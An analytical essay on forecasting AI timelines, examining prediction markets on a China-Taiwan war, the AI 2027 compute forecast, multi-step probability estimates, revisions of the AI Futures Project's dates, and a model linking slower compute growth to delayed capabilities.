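The prediction market Manifold has a question titled *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* In December 2025 traders gave an 18% chance that it would. The question's creator wanted to know whether the disruption to chip supply would outweigh the boost from massive military research. That estimate deserves little weight, because only 627 units of play money had been traded, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a single new user.

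If war breaks out before the forecasting site Metaculus has settled its own question on the date of AGI, the question's creator will use the Metaculus forecast to decide whether timelines got shorter. If there is no war, nobody wins or loses. But the title is about the effect a war would have, and a Metaculus forecast would also reflect what the war revealed. If China attacked because its leaders had learned that an American company was close to AGI, forecasters might bring their dates forward. The question could then resolve to yes even though the war had delayed AI by years. An impressive new model released in the same month could have the same effect. The underlying problem, as one trader commented, is that nobody gets to observe the world in which the war didn't happen.

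On the causal question, 18% seems reasonable and perhaps a little high. Another trader argued that a war would probably be too short for the extra research to outweigh the trouble with chips. Military money also can't buy chips that aren't being made. The quickest way for a war to speed up AI would be for a government to give existing chips to one project. A project that seized the world's whole installed stock at the end of 2025 would have had about nine times as much compute as OpenAI. That equals about 19 months of growth at OpenAI's fourfold annual rate, and the real gain would be smaller because no government would take every chip. The gain would also happen only once, while the loss from idle fabs would grow until they restarted.

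A more specific question avoids some of these problems. In Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030*, traders forecast how much computing speed a dollar will buy ten years after an invasion, compared with before it. They gave a 29% chance to more than an eightfold gain and 19% to a decline, with a median a little under fourfold. If the recent improvement of about 30% a year continued, the gain over ten years would be about fourteenfold.

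The difference is equivalent to about five years of progress, but the invasion may not account for all of it, because the traders might expect progress to slow anyway. To find out, somebody would have to ask the same question about a world without an invasion. Even then, the answer would cover only the price of computing speed, not the number of chips on sale.

### Inside the AI 2027 compute forecast

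Most published forecasts do not include a war scenario. Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 follows a single path, and it is unusually easy to break into its components because it multiplies a few growth rates together.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 1.35× | Epoch AI's historical trend and the reported performance of Nvidia's next chips | The average chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best |
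| Chip production | 1.65× | Suppliers' past growth and expansion plans | Suppliers exceed their plans, but manufacturing gets harder |
| World compute | 2.25× | Product of the two rates above | The stock was 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 |
| Leading company's share | 1.5× | OpenAI's reported compute costs in 2024 | The share rises from about 5% to 15–20% by the end of 2027 |
| Leading company's compute | 3.4× | Product of the two rates above | |

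For chip efficiency, Dean checked the historical trend against Nvidia's product plans. He expected the Rubin chip to be in wide use around 2027, and to be six times as fast as the H100 while using 2.4 times as much silicon. That is an improvement of 2.5 times in speed per unit of silicon over three years, or about 1.36 times a year. The Rubin figure relied partly on rumour, but it agreed with a trend based on many earlier chips, so the efficiency estimate is probably the best-supported number in the forecast.

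The production rate involves more guesswork. Dean thought advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit output. Capacity for both had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and the main suppliers expected it to grow about 1.6-fold a year after that. He guessed that they would beat their projections and double capacity each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the result, roughly 1.65, is very close to the suppliers' own projection.

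Dean did not expect the 2.25-fold rate to last beyond 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer capacity in 2023, which left plenty of room to expand, but he expected wafers to become scarce after 2027 and growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power produced would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

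The leading company's share is the weakest input. From reports of what OpenAI paid for compute, Dean estimated that it had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, around 5% of the world's total. For the end of 2027 he had only a projection. A rise from 5% to 15% would mean 1.44-fold growth a year, and a rise to 20% would mean 1.59-fold, so 1.5 is a rounded middle value. He uses 1.4 instead when he projects training runs.

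That small difference grows as it compounds. Over three years, 3.4-fold annual growth would take OpenAI from 460,000 to about 18 million. If its share of the world's stock instead grew 1.4-fold a year from 5%, and that stock reached Dean's projected 100 million, OpenAI would have about 14 million. If its share stayed at 5%, it would have only 5 million.

### Where the scenario enters the numbers

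Dean describes his sections on chip production and on who gets the chips as relatively independent of the AI 2027 scenario. He says the later sections, on how a leading company uses its compute, how many AI researchers it runs and what it earns, are "far more conditional" on the rapid progress the scenario assumes.

The labels on the individual sections are less consistent. The section on compute use carries a warning that it is a best guess. But the section on automated research has the same label as the section on chip production, "uncertain but informed", even though it has superintelligent AI arriving at the end of 2027 and making AI research 2,000 times faster. Its calculations about memory and chip speeds are informed, but the arrival of superintelligence is an assumption from the scenario that no public data on chips can support.

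The scenario also affects the parts that Dean calls independent. In his forecast, AI is helping to design chips by 2027, which raises the efficiency of that year's average chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. That adds only about 5 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 100 million. The effect on the leading company's share is probably much larger. Dean forecasts that the company will be earning $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, building its own data centres and designing its own chips with AI's help. He also forecasts that Google and Meta will devote 80% to 90% of their compute to developing AGI, up from about 30%. If AI improved more slowly, companies would have less reason to do any of this.

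How much compute goes into a training run depends on further assumptions. Agent-2, a fictional model in the scenario, trains from April 2026 to March 2027. Dean assumes an average world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents in that period, of which the leader has 14% and uses 36% of that for training. At 30% utilisation, the rate in his compute budget, this gives

$$38 \times 10^6 \times 0.14 \times 0.36 \times 10^{15} \times 0.30 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

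which he rounds to 2 × 10^28. The 36% is among the least certain of these numbers. Dean put research experiments at just 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, or 24% with synthetic data included. Epoch AI's later estimate of about two thirds also covers unreleased models, which Dean counts as training. That explains some of the gap. The rest shows how little outsiders knew about these shares.

In the scenario, fast progress brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces more progress. The 3.4-fold figure therefore depends partly on the assumption that AI will advance as quickly as AI 2027 describes, so it isn't independent evidence for that pace. A forecaster who expects slower progress could keep the 2.25-fold growth in world compute roughly unchanged but should re-estimate the leader's share.

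Other writers reuse Dean's numbers without their conditions. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post, applies the rates of 2.25 and 1.5 to two scenarios in which Taiwan is destroyed, in March or in November 2026. Such scenarios are easy to calculate because the two factors are separate. If chip deliveries stopped completely, the factor for the world's compute would fall to 1, and the leader's compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, through its rising share. But the post describes 2.25 as growth in compute production and 1.5 as growth in an "AI-related share", whereas Dean used them for growth in the installed stock and in one company's share of it. And a share that rose in peacetime because revenue was booming might not keep rising in a war.

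### A chain of ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a different design for their 2023 paper, an entry in a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. They set a high bar for "transformative AGI", which would require AI to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, and be in use at scale, by 2043. They list ten events that must all happen and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

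| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
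| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%. The estimate is low mostly because of the technical steps, above all the cost of running AGI. Removing the risk of war would raise it only to about 0.6%.

The war step is itself a small forecast by scenario. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, with most of the risk coming from Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond the deadline at 75%. Progress therefore stays on schedule with probability

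$$0.60 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

For the 40% estimate, they drew on a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, who gave a conflict over Taiwan a 14% chance within five years. At a constant annual risk, that becomes 36% over fifteen years. They were initially inclined to go lower than the superforecasters, with about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but raised their estimate because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more tempting and more dangerous.

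Critics have objected that the estimates for the derailment steps are not properly conditional on the other steps. The war step is supposed to be conditional on chip production having grown massively. Much of that new capacity would presumably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage than it would today. Yet the 75% relies heavily on TSMC's present dominance. The regulation step has a similar problem. Strict regulation would probably slow the technical steps too, so if those have all succeeded, strict regulation is less likely to have happened.

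The timing of a war is also unclear. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the rare cases where they are, they will mostly have finished shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for a war to derail anything afterwards. The wars that matter must therefore come earlier, while the technology is still developing. But the paper raises the odds of war partly on the grounds that AGI already exists and alarms other countries. These claims are compatible if an expensive AGI arrives years before a cheap one, in which case the higher odds apply only to the years in between.

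The design also includes steps for setbacks but none for unexpected good luck. An international race could bring in enormous funding, or an expensive early AGI could find a cheaper way to build the next one. If three such surprises each had a 1% chance of letting a world meet the deadline when it otherwise would not, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 3.3%. Even 1% may be too high, since such a world might otherwise miss the deadline by decades. But when the starting figure is this low, small chances of good luck affect it more than any of the derailments do.

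Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the complaint that multiplying ten probabilities always gives a small one. They acknowledge the example of Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with a 50% chance at each. A candidate who had survived five of those stages would surely have had better than even odds in the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their own probabilities take the earlier steps into account, and that the same method gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. That result shows that multiplying many probabilities can give a high number, but not that the individual probabilities for 2043 are right.

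The deadline also limits what forecasters can learn about compute shocks from the war step. A three-year delay changes the answer only in worlds where transformative AGI would otherwise have arrived in the three years before the deadline. The paper advises readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially, because there would be less time for anything to go wrong. To estimate how a shock affects timelines, a forecaster needs the length of the delay, which a chain of yes-or-no steps leaves out.

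### Forecasting the fastest feasible path

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stated that its timelines were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. Its earlier material had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had assumed there would be none.

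The project argued that a forecast on this condition is more informative than one that also includes a guess about how much governments will slow AI. That is reasonable for some purposes. For example, a government considering a limit on training needs to know what would happen without one, and a forecast that includes a 30% chance of a limit can't provide that.

But readers who want to know when AI will reach a milestone have to add the missing scenarios themselves. In the three-scenario example, quoting only the forecast for continued growth would give 60% instead of 50%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's output for possible errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Those adjustments concern technical progress, so they don't account for the slowdowns that the forecast leaves out.

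The condition's boundary isn't entirely clear either. The project's model takes a forecast of compute growth as an input, so an expected slowdown in data-centre construction can still affect the dates it forecasts. Government limits on AI are outside the forecast. A war over Taiwan or a credit bust is harder to classify, because either would make progress slower than the technology allowed without anyone having decided to slow AI. Taken literally, the condition may already have failed in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons.

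Adding the slowdowns back into the forecast requires more than the probability that governments intervene, because they are most likely to act when AI is advancing fastest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2028 without intervention, and that there is a 10% chance governments intervene and delay it past that date. The chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 then falls to 45% if intervention is unrelated to how fast AI is progressing, but to 40% if governments intervene only when AI would otherwise reach it by then.

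This is also why a reader has to treat the condition as imposed from outside, not as evidence about how capable AI became. The forecast describes what would happen if nobody held AI back. If we learn in 2030 that nobody did, one possible reason is that AI never became capable enough to alarm anyone.

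## How forecasts are revised and scored

When news arrives, a forecaster who works with separate scenarios can change how likely each one is and leave the rest of the forecast alone. In the earlier three-scenario example, the milestone had a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Suppose several large buyers of chips now cut their spending guidance. The forecaster judges how likely such a cut would be in each scenario, and Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

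$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(S_i)\,P(E \mid S_i)}{\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(E \mid S_j)}$$

Here *E* is the cut in guidance, and the *S* terms are the scenarios. The chances of a cut listed below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of a cut | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 60% | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Slower growth | 30% | 40% | 12% | 60% |
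| Supply interruption | 10% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 100% |

The last column is each product divided by their total. The milestone's chances within the scenarios are still 60%, 40% and 20%, so its overall chance falls to

$$0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 38\%$$

Much of this fall depends on the assumption that a guidance cut has only a 5% chance if growth continues. Companies sometimes do cut guidance during growth, as Microsoft did in October 2026 when its suppliers were late. If the forecaster puts that chance at 20% instead, the probability of the milestone falls only to 45%.

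If no cut comes, the milestone's chance should rise to 53%, because the absence of a cut is also evidence. The two possible revised forecasts, 38% after a cut and 53% without one, must average to the original 50% when weighted by how likely each outcome was. A forecaster who expects the next piece of news to lower the forecast on average should lower it now.

The rule also goes wrong if the forecaster counts one piece of news several times. Suppose four companies cut guidance in the same week because the same lenders had raised their rates. Treating these as four independent signals would lower the milestone's chance to 31% and the chance of continued growth to less than one in a thousand. If the companies cut guidance because customers were leaving, the milestone's chances within the scenarios should fall as well.

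### Early and late signals

Forecasters' early evidence is mostly about plans, and good evidence of working compute may not arrive until a year after the shock.

| Signal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A year or more before the chips work | Totals mix minimum payments with ceilings, and buyers can cancel some contracts |
| Spending guidance | Up to a year before the spending | It covers one year, and higher prices raise it without adding compute |
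| GPU-hour prices | Within days or weeks | They rise both when demand jumps and when supply falls, and indices disagree |
| Permits | Months or years before a site opens | Builders may never finish the site, and a permit rarely shows who will use it |
| Installed power | After the chips are running | Few developers disclose it, and outsiders must guess which chips draw the power |
| Disclosed training runs | Months after the run, if at all | Developers now publish very little about them |

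Permits can give forecasters early notice of new data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* lists a Microsoft site at 47 megawatts in May 2024, citing a Texas state filing numbered for 2023. A forecaster reading the state's register could have known about the site well before it used any power.

Chips are sold before they are used, and the delay between sale and use changes. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Sellers may also record revenue before the cloud company has the chips, for instance when a server maker buys them. A forecaster who assumes a fixed delay could mistake faster installation for faster production.

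Late signals are also inexact. Epoch AI excludes the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. It says this choice may change the estimates for those developers by around 10% to 25%, so a real 15% loss of compute could easily go undetected.

Some early reports prove accurate. In May 2026 Epoch AI relayed a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The company's prospectus later put the half-year total at $8.95 billion, close to the $9 billion those figures imply. But the forecast was made only a few weeks ahead, and contracts had already largely fixed the spending.

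### Compute forecasts against what happened

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents to be available by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold and 12 to 16 million were working. Dean's forecast was therefore about 10% too low for sales, or 13% to 50% too high for working chips. He calculated his total by adding up production, so sales are probably the fairer comparison.

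Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the total to grow about 2.1-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled. If cumulative sales tripled too, they were only 6.7 million at the end of 2024, so Dean set the starting point too high and the growth too low. The forecast came close because these two larger errors largely cancelled. They won't keep cancelling, because only the growth error compounds.

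Dean's power forecast was less accurate. He forecast 15 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates about 30 GW at that date. The two figures may not count the same facilities, but Dean also assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, when OpenAI's fleet was using about 1,100.

According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. A preview version of the Europe 2031 page gave the project's newer estimate as 300 GW, from a scenario the project had not yet published. The final page omits that number and says only that the project's forthcoming work implies "somewhat slower" growth. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand and may have changed since.

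If it is right, the cut in expected growth is larger than the cut in the total. Growing from Dean's 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 435 GW at the end of 2030 requires almost doubling every year, while growing from 30 GW to 300 GW over the same period requires a 1.6-fold increase each year. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It expects about 370 GW in 2031. At that pace, the world would reach 435 GW in the second half of 2032 at the earliest, close to two years later than the first forecast.

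Part of the revision may be justified without new evidence, because Dean already expected slower growth after 2027. His table ends with 62 GW in 2027, of which 33 GW is new that year. If chip production then grows 1.25-fold a year, as he expected, and power per unit of silicon keeps rising about 20% a year, as it does in the table, the total reaches just under 300 GW in 2030. This estimate is rough because the table stops three years earlier, but 435 GW looks high even on Dean's original reasoning.

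By contrast, OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to a reported $750 billion, and then to $856 billion in July. Some of that 43% increase may reflect higher prices. If OpenAI's cost per unit of compute rose by about 30%, as GPU-hour prices had by late May, $856 billion would buy only about 10% more compute than $600 billion would have bought at the old prices. OpenAI rents much of its capacity on long contracts, so its unit cost probably rose less and its planned compute probably grew by more than 10%.

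OpenAI's power targets give a better idea of its planned growth. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* compares the new target with a 10 GW commitment from January 2025, and reports that capacity has grown about threefold a year. At that rate OpenAI would go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW in mid-2028. Reaching 30 GW at the end of 2030 takes growth of only about 1.7-fold a year, so even the tripled target implies a clear slowdown.

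### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed accounts of how its forecasts have changed. The table gives the median dates for AGI from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 dates apply the shift of about 1.5 years that the project reported that month.

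| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers exaggerated the first part of this history. Several compared 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, with the later median dates. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so the comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Some articles also mistakenly reported a prediction made with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

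In December 2025 the project replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions' forecasts for a "superhuman coder", an AI that would far outperform a leading company's programmers. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The post divides this five-year delay roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
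|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input to better methods | 1 year |
| Other parameters | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from a measured disappointment, which was that time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. Most of the rest came from rethinking. The old model had assumed, without its builders noticing, that doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency indefinitely. In the new model further improvements get harder to find. The old one also contained a bug that made early AI systems look too helpful. Its builders could in principle have found both problems in April 2025. (If the old model used a plain exponential trend for time horizons, the gap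 between the two versions shrinks to 3.25 years.)

Lifland's forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025 he had forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, later than the model's estimate, because he suspected the model had mistakes. Allowing for unknown errors turned out to be one of the better judgements in the exercise.

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relied more on new data. It brought forward the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder, the project's name for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon tests, and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had done well on them. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5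 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his shift came from lowering this requirement, a judgement prompted by the data but not determined by it.

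By August 2026 the dates had become slightly earlier again, and the project had added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simple form, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate, so the remaining time is

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

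where *T* is the doubling time, *U*₀ is today's uplift and *U*\* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's estimates, which the AI Futures Project lists, are 5 months, 2 and 20. They give 21 months, or about May 2028.

His figure for today's uplift is weakly supported. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With an uplift of 1.2, the formula gives 33 months instead of 21, so even changing today's figure this much moves the date by only a year. If the doubling time is about 3.6 months, as staff surveys suggest, the wait from an uplift of 2 is 15 months.

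All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent. The same forecasters chose the settings for all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own settings.

The update has a more serious gap for compute shocks, because the project had not updated its compute and staffing inputs since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, discloses this and writes that he had since become more optimistic about capital spending. The August dates therefore don't reflect most of what was learned in 2026 about chip orders, rents and the war in the Gulf, and the investment boom does not explain why the dates moved earlier.

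### Scoring AI 2027

A forecast of AGI for 2030 will not have a final score for years, but people can grade a detailed scenario along the way. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides each quantity's actual change by the change predicted in the scenario, and calls the ratio the pace of progress. The overall pace was about 65%, ranging from 58% to 66% depending on the method.

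To turn a pace *p* into a date, divide the time the scenario allowed by *p*:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_0 + \frac{t_{\text{scenario}} - t_0}{p}$$

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI progressing from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. The expected slowdown in these inputs therefore delays the forecast by between half a year and a year.

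The individual results vary much more than the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. Time horizons were at 104% of the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a typical run of the April 2025 model that fits the scenario, or at 66% if it is taken from the project's original published curve, which contained an error.

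Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The graders' best guess was that nobody had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, although they were extremely unsure. This suggests that a general chip shortage was not why reality fell behind the scenario in 2025. Developers had roughly the compute Dean expected, but either used it differently or got less from it.

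The overall score also depends on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the mean pace to 75% and the median to 84%. The graders averaged by category instead because they think compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities are. That choice is defensible, but it affects the projected dates. At a pace of 84%, the events predicted for 2027 would start around May 2027, and at 58%, around April 2028.

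Changes in the graders' beliefs also affect the score. AI 2027 had assumed too high an uplift for early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study showing that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The graders later lowered that estimate, and their figure for the end of 2025 was then close to their original estimate for the start of the year. One of them explained in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the very low score for uplift mostly reflects this revision of its level and is little evidence of how fast it grew.

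In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the project had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the list. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst results and compute one of the best, so the net effect of removing them is hard to guess, and the difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of acceleration.

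A good score for 2025 is also weak evidence for the most important claim in AI 2027, that AI research will speed up dramatically in 2027 once AI can do the coding. Someone who expects steady progress without that feedback could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and received the same score.

### When a small update is reasonable

Larger groups of forecasters overestimated some measures of AI progress in 2025 and underestimated others. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Whether AI seemed ahead of or behind schedule therefore depended on the measure used.

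Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that low benchmark scores give forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Individuals may have more reason to change theirs. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so low scores count against their view in particular. Others expect rapid benchmark gains but still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up.

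By Bayes' rule, a high score should barely change these sceptics' views, because they think such a score is about equally likely whether human-level AI is near or distant. To an observer, this looks the same as stubbornness. Survey medians can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as how AGI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, a gap far larger than any delay a chip shortage would plausibly cause.

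Forecasters can make their revisions easier to judge by saying in advance what would change their minds. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier arrival dates, and twofold or less for later ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, and by August he had moved his dates earlier, in line with what he had written. He gave no such thresholds for compute.

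## Slower compute growth and later capabilities: the proportional argument

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose a simple rule for converting slower compute growth into later capability dates. They argue that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of a developer's R&D compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, so each further doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

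Better algorithms do nothing to soften a slowdown under this rule, because it assumes that finding them takes compute too.

### Deriving the rule

The model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(A\,C)$$

Here *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is software efficiency. *F* can be any smooth function.

To explain where *A* comes from, Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

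$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β*, which is positive, makes each further percentage gain harder as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not people, is the bottleneck in research, which they acknowledge is contestable.

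Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If software efficiency grows too fast, the denominator outruns the numerator and progress slows. If it grows too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles where the two grow together. With *g* for a growth rate, that is

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

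The horizon grows because training compute and software efficiency both grow:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate *g*, the two equations combine into

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

This is a proportional rule as long as *γ* is constant. The evidence that it is constant comes from 2018 to 2025, when OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the equation, this is possible only if *γ* was constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and what it paid for them.

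The claim that compute caused the horizon to grow depends on the two assumptions, because the historical record alone cannot establish it. OpenAI's headcount also grew exponentially in those years, so it would form a straight line on the same kind of plot.

### What a slowdown costs in months

Growth rates in this model are logarithmic and can be counted in doublings per year. Compute that quadruples every year doubles twice a year, so slowing from fourfold to twofold annual growth halves the rate. Under the proportional rule, the horizon's doubling time then doubles.

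Take a horizon of 16 hours, doubling every four months, and a target of one work-month. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay by one of the people who work on METR's metric, counts a work-month as 167 hours and compares it to the first project of a new hire. Getting there takes

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4\ \text{doublings}$$

or about 14 months. If compute growth halves, it takes 27. The table adds two other rates of compute growth.

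| Compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4 months | 14 |
| 3× | 5 months | 17 |
| 2× | 8 months | 27 |
| 1.5× | 14 months | 46 |

A slowdown from fourfold to threefold compute growth delays capabilities by less than four months. OpenAI and Anthropic would face this slowdown if they could grow only as fast as an industry whose compute is tripling. A fall to 1.5-fold growth delays capabilities by more than two and a half years.

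The delay would not start at once, because growth in software efficiency takes time to settle at its new rate. If *λ* is 1 and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, software efficiency growth gets halfway to its new rate in about seven months. If *λ* is 0.5, that takes 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues consider the adjustment fast enough to ignore, and they also leave out the time a developer needs to train and release a model. The horizon trend should therefore slow some time after growth in chip deliveries does, and a few quarters of continued progress would not prove that compute doesn't matter.

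### A test on Llama and Qwen

The assumption that *γ* is constant is easy to test. If it holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different families of models.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each comes in several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way. They mostly inferred the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

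This gave 30 points, each for one model on one benchmark. They fitted a single slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left over after allowing for those levels (the shared-slope R²).

The line flattened somewhat at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss with a better balance of size and data, which raised the R² to 0.949.

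The fitted value of *γ* is 0.454, so if methods don't change, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. Horizons doubled about every seven months while training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods must have produced the rest of the growth in horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that contribution at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

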